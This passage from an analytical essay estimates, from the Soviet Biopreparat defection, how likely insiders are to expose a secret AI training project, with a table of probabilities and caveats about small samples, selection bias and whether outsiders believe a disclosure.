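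1 − *e*^(−1,500/7,500) ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percent. This assumes that all 500 people on the AI project know enough to expose it. If its managers divided the work as strictly as Biopreparat did, and only 50 of them knew enough, the chance would drop to 2 percent.

Both the 1 percent and the 18 percent depend on a single defection, which is too little evidence to treat either as a forecast. When a rate is estimated from the wait for one event, the usual 95 percent range runs from about a fortieth of the estimate to 3.7 times the estimate. The AI staff may also behave quite differently from Soviet scientists, so the last column of the table shows the results if they are ten times as likely to talk.

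| Soviet insiders who could have exposed the program | Chance of exposure for the AI project | Range, given only one event | If AI staff are ten times as likely to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1% | 0.03% to 4% | 11% |
| 500 | 18% | 0.5% to 52% | 86% |

The factor of ten is a guess. Employees of a private company can resign, travel and call a reporter far more easily than Biopreparat's staff could. A secret state project would probably fall between the two, depending on the state. Its staff might also be fewer than 500 if AI did more of the research, which would leave fewer people who could defect.

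The Soviet program is also an unrepresentative example. It is famous because it stayed hidden for so long, so a disclosure rate based on it may be too low for secret programs in general. But programs that nobody ever exposed are missing from the record, which biases the evidence toward a rate that is too high. Employees also influence one another, and a dismissal or an accident might prompt several of them to speak in the same month or persuade all of them to keep quiet.

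Finally, a disclosure counts as decisive in this arithmetic only if somebody believes it. British analysts could check Pasechnik's account against other evidence, whereas American agencies believed Curveball's false story about Iraq without such support. Outsiders could more easily judge an engineer's account of a secret AI training project if they already had data on chip sales, power estimates and photographs to compare it with.
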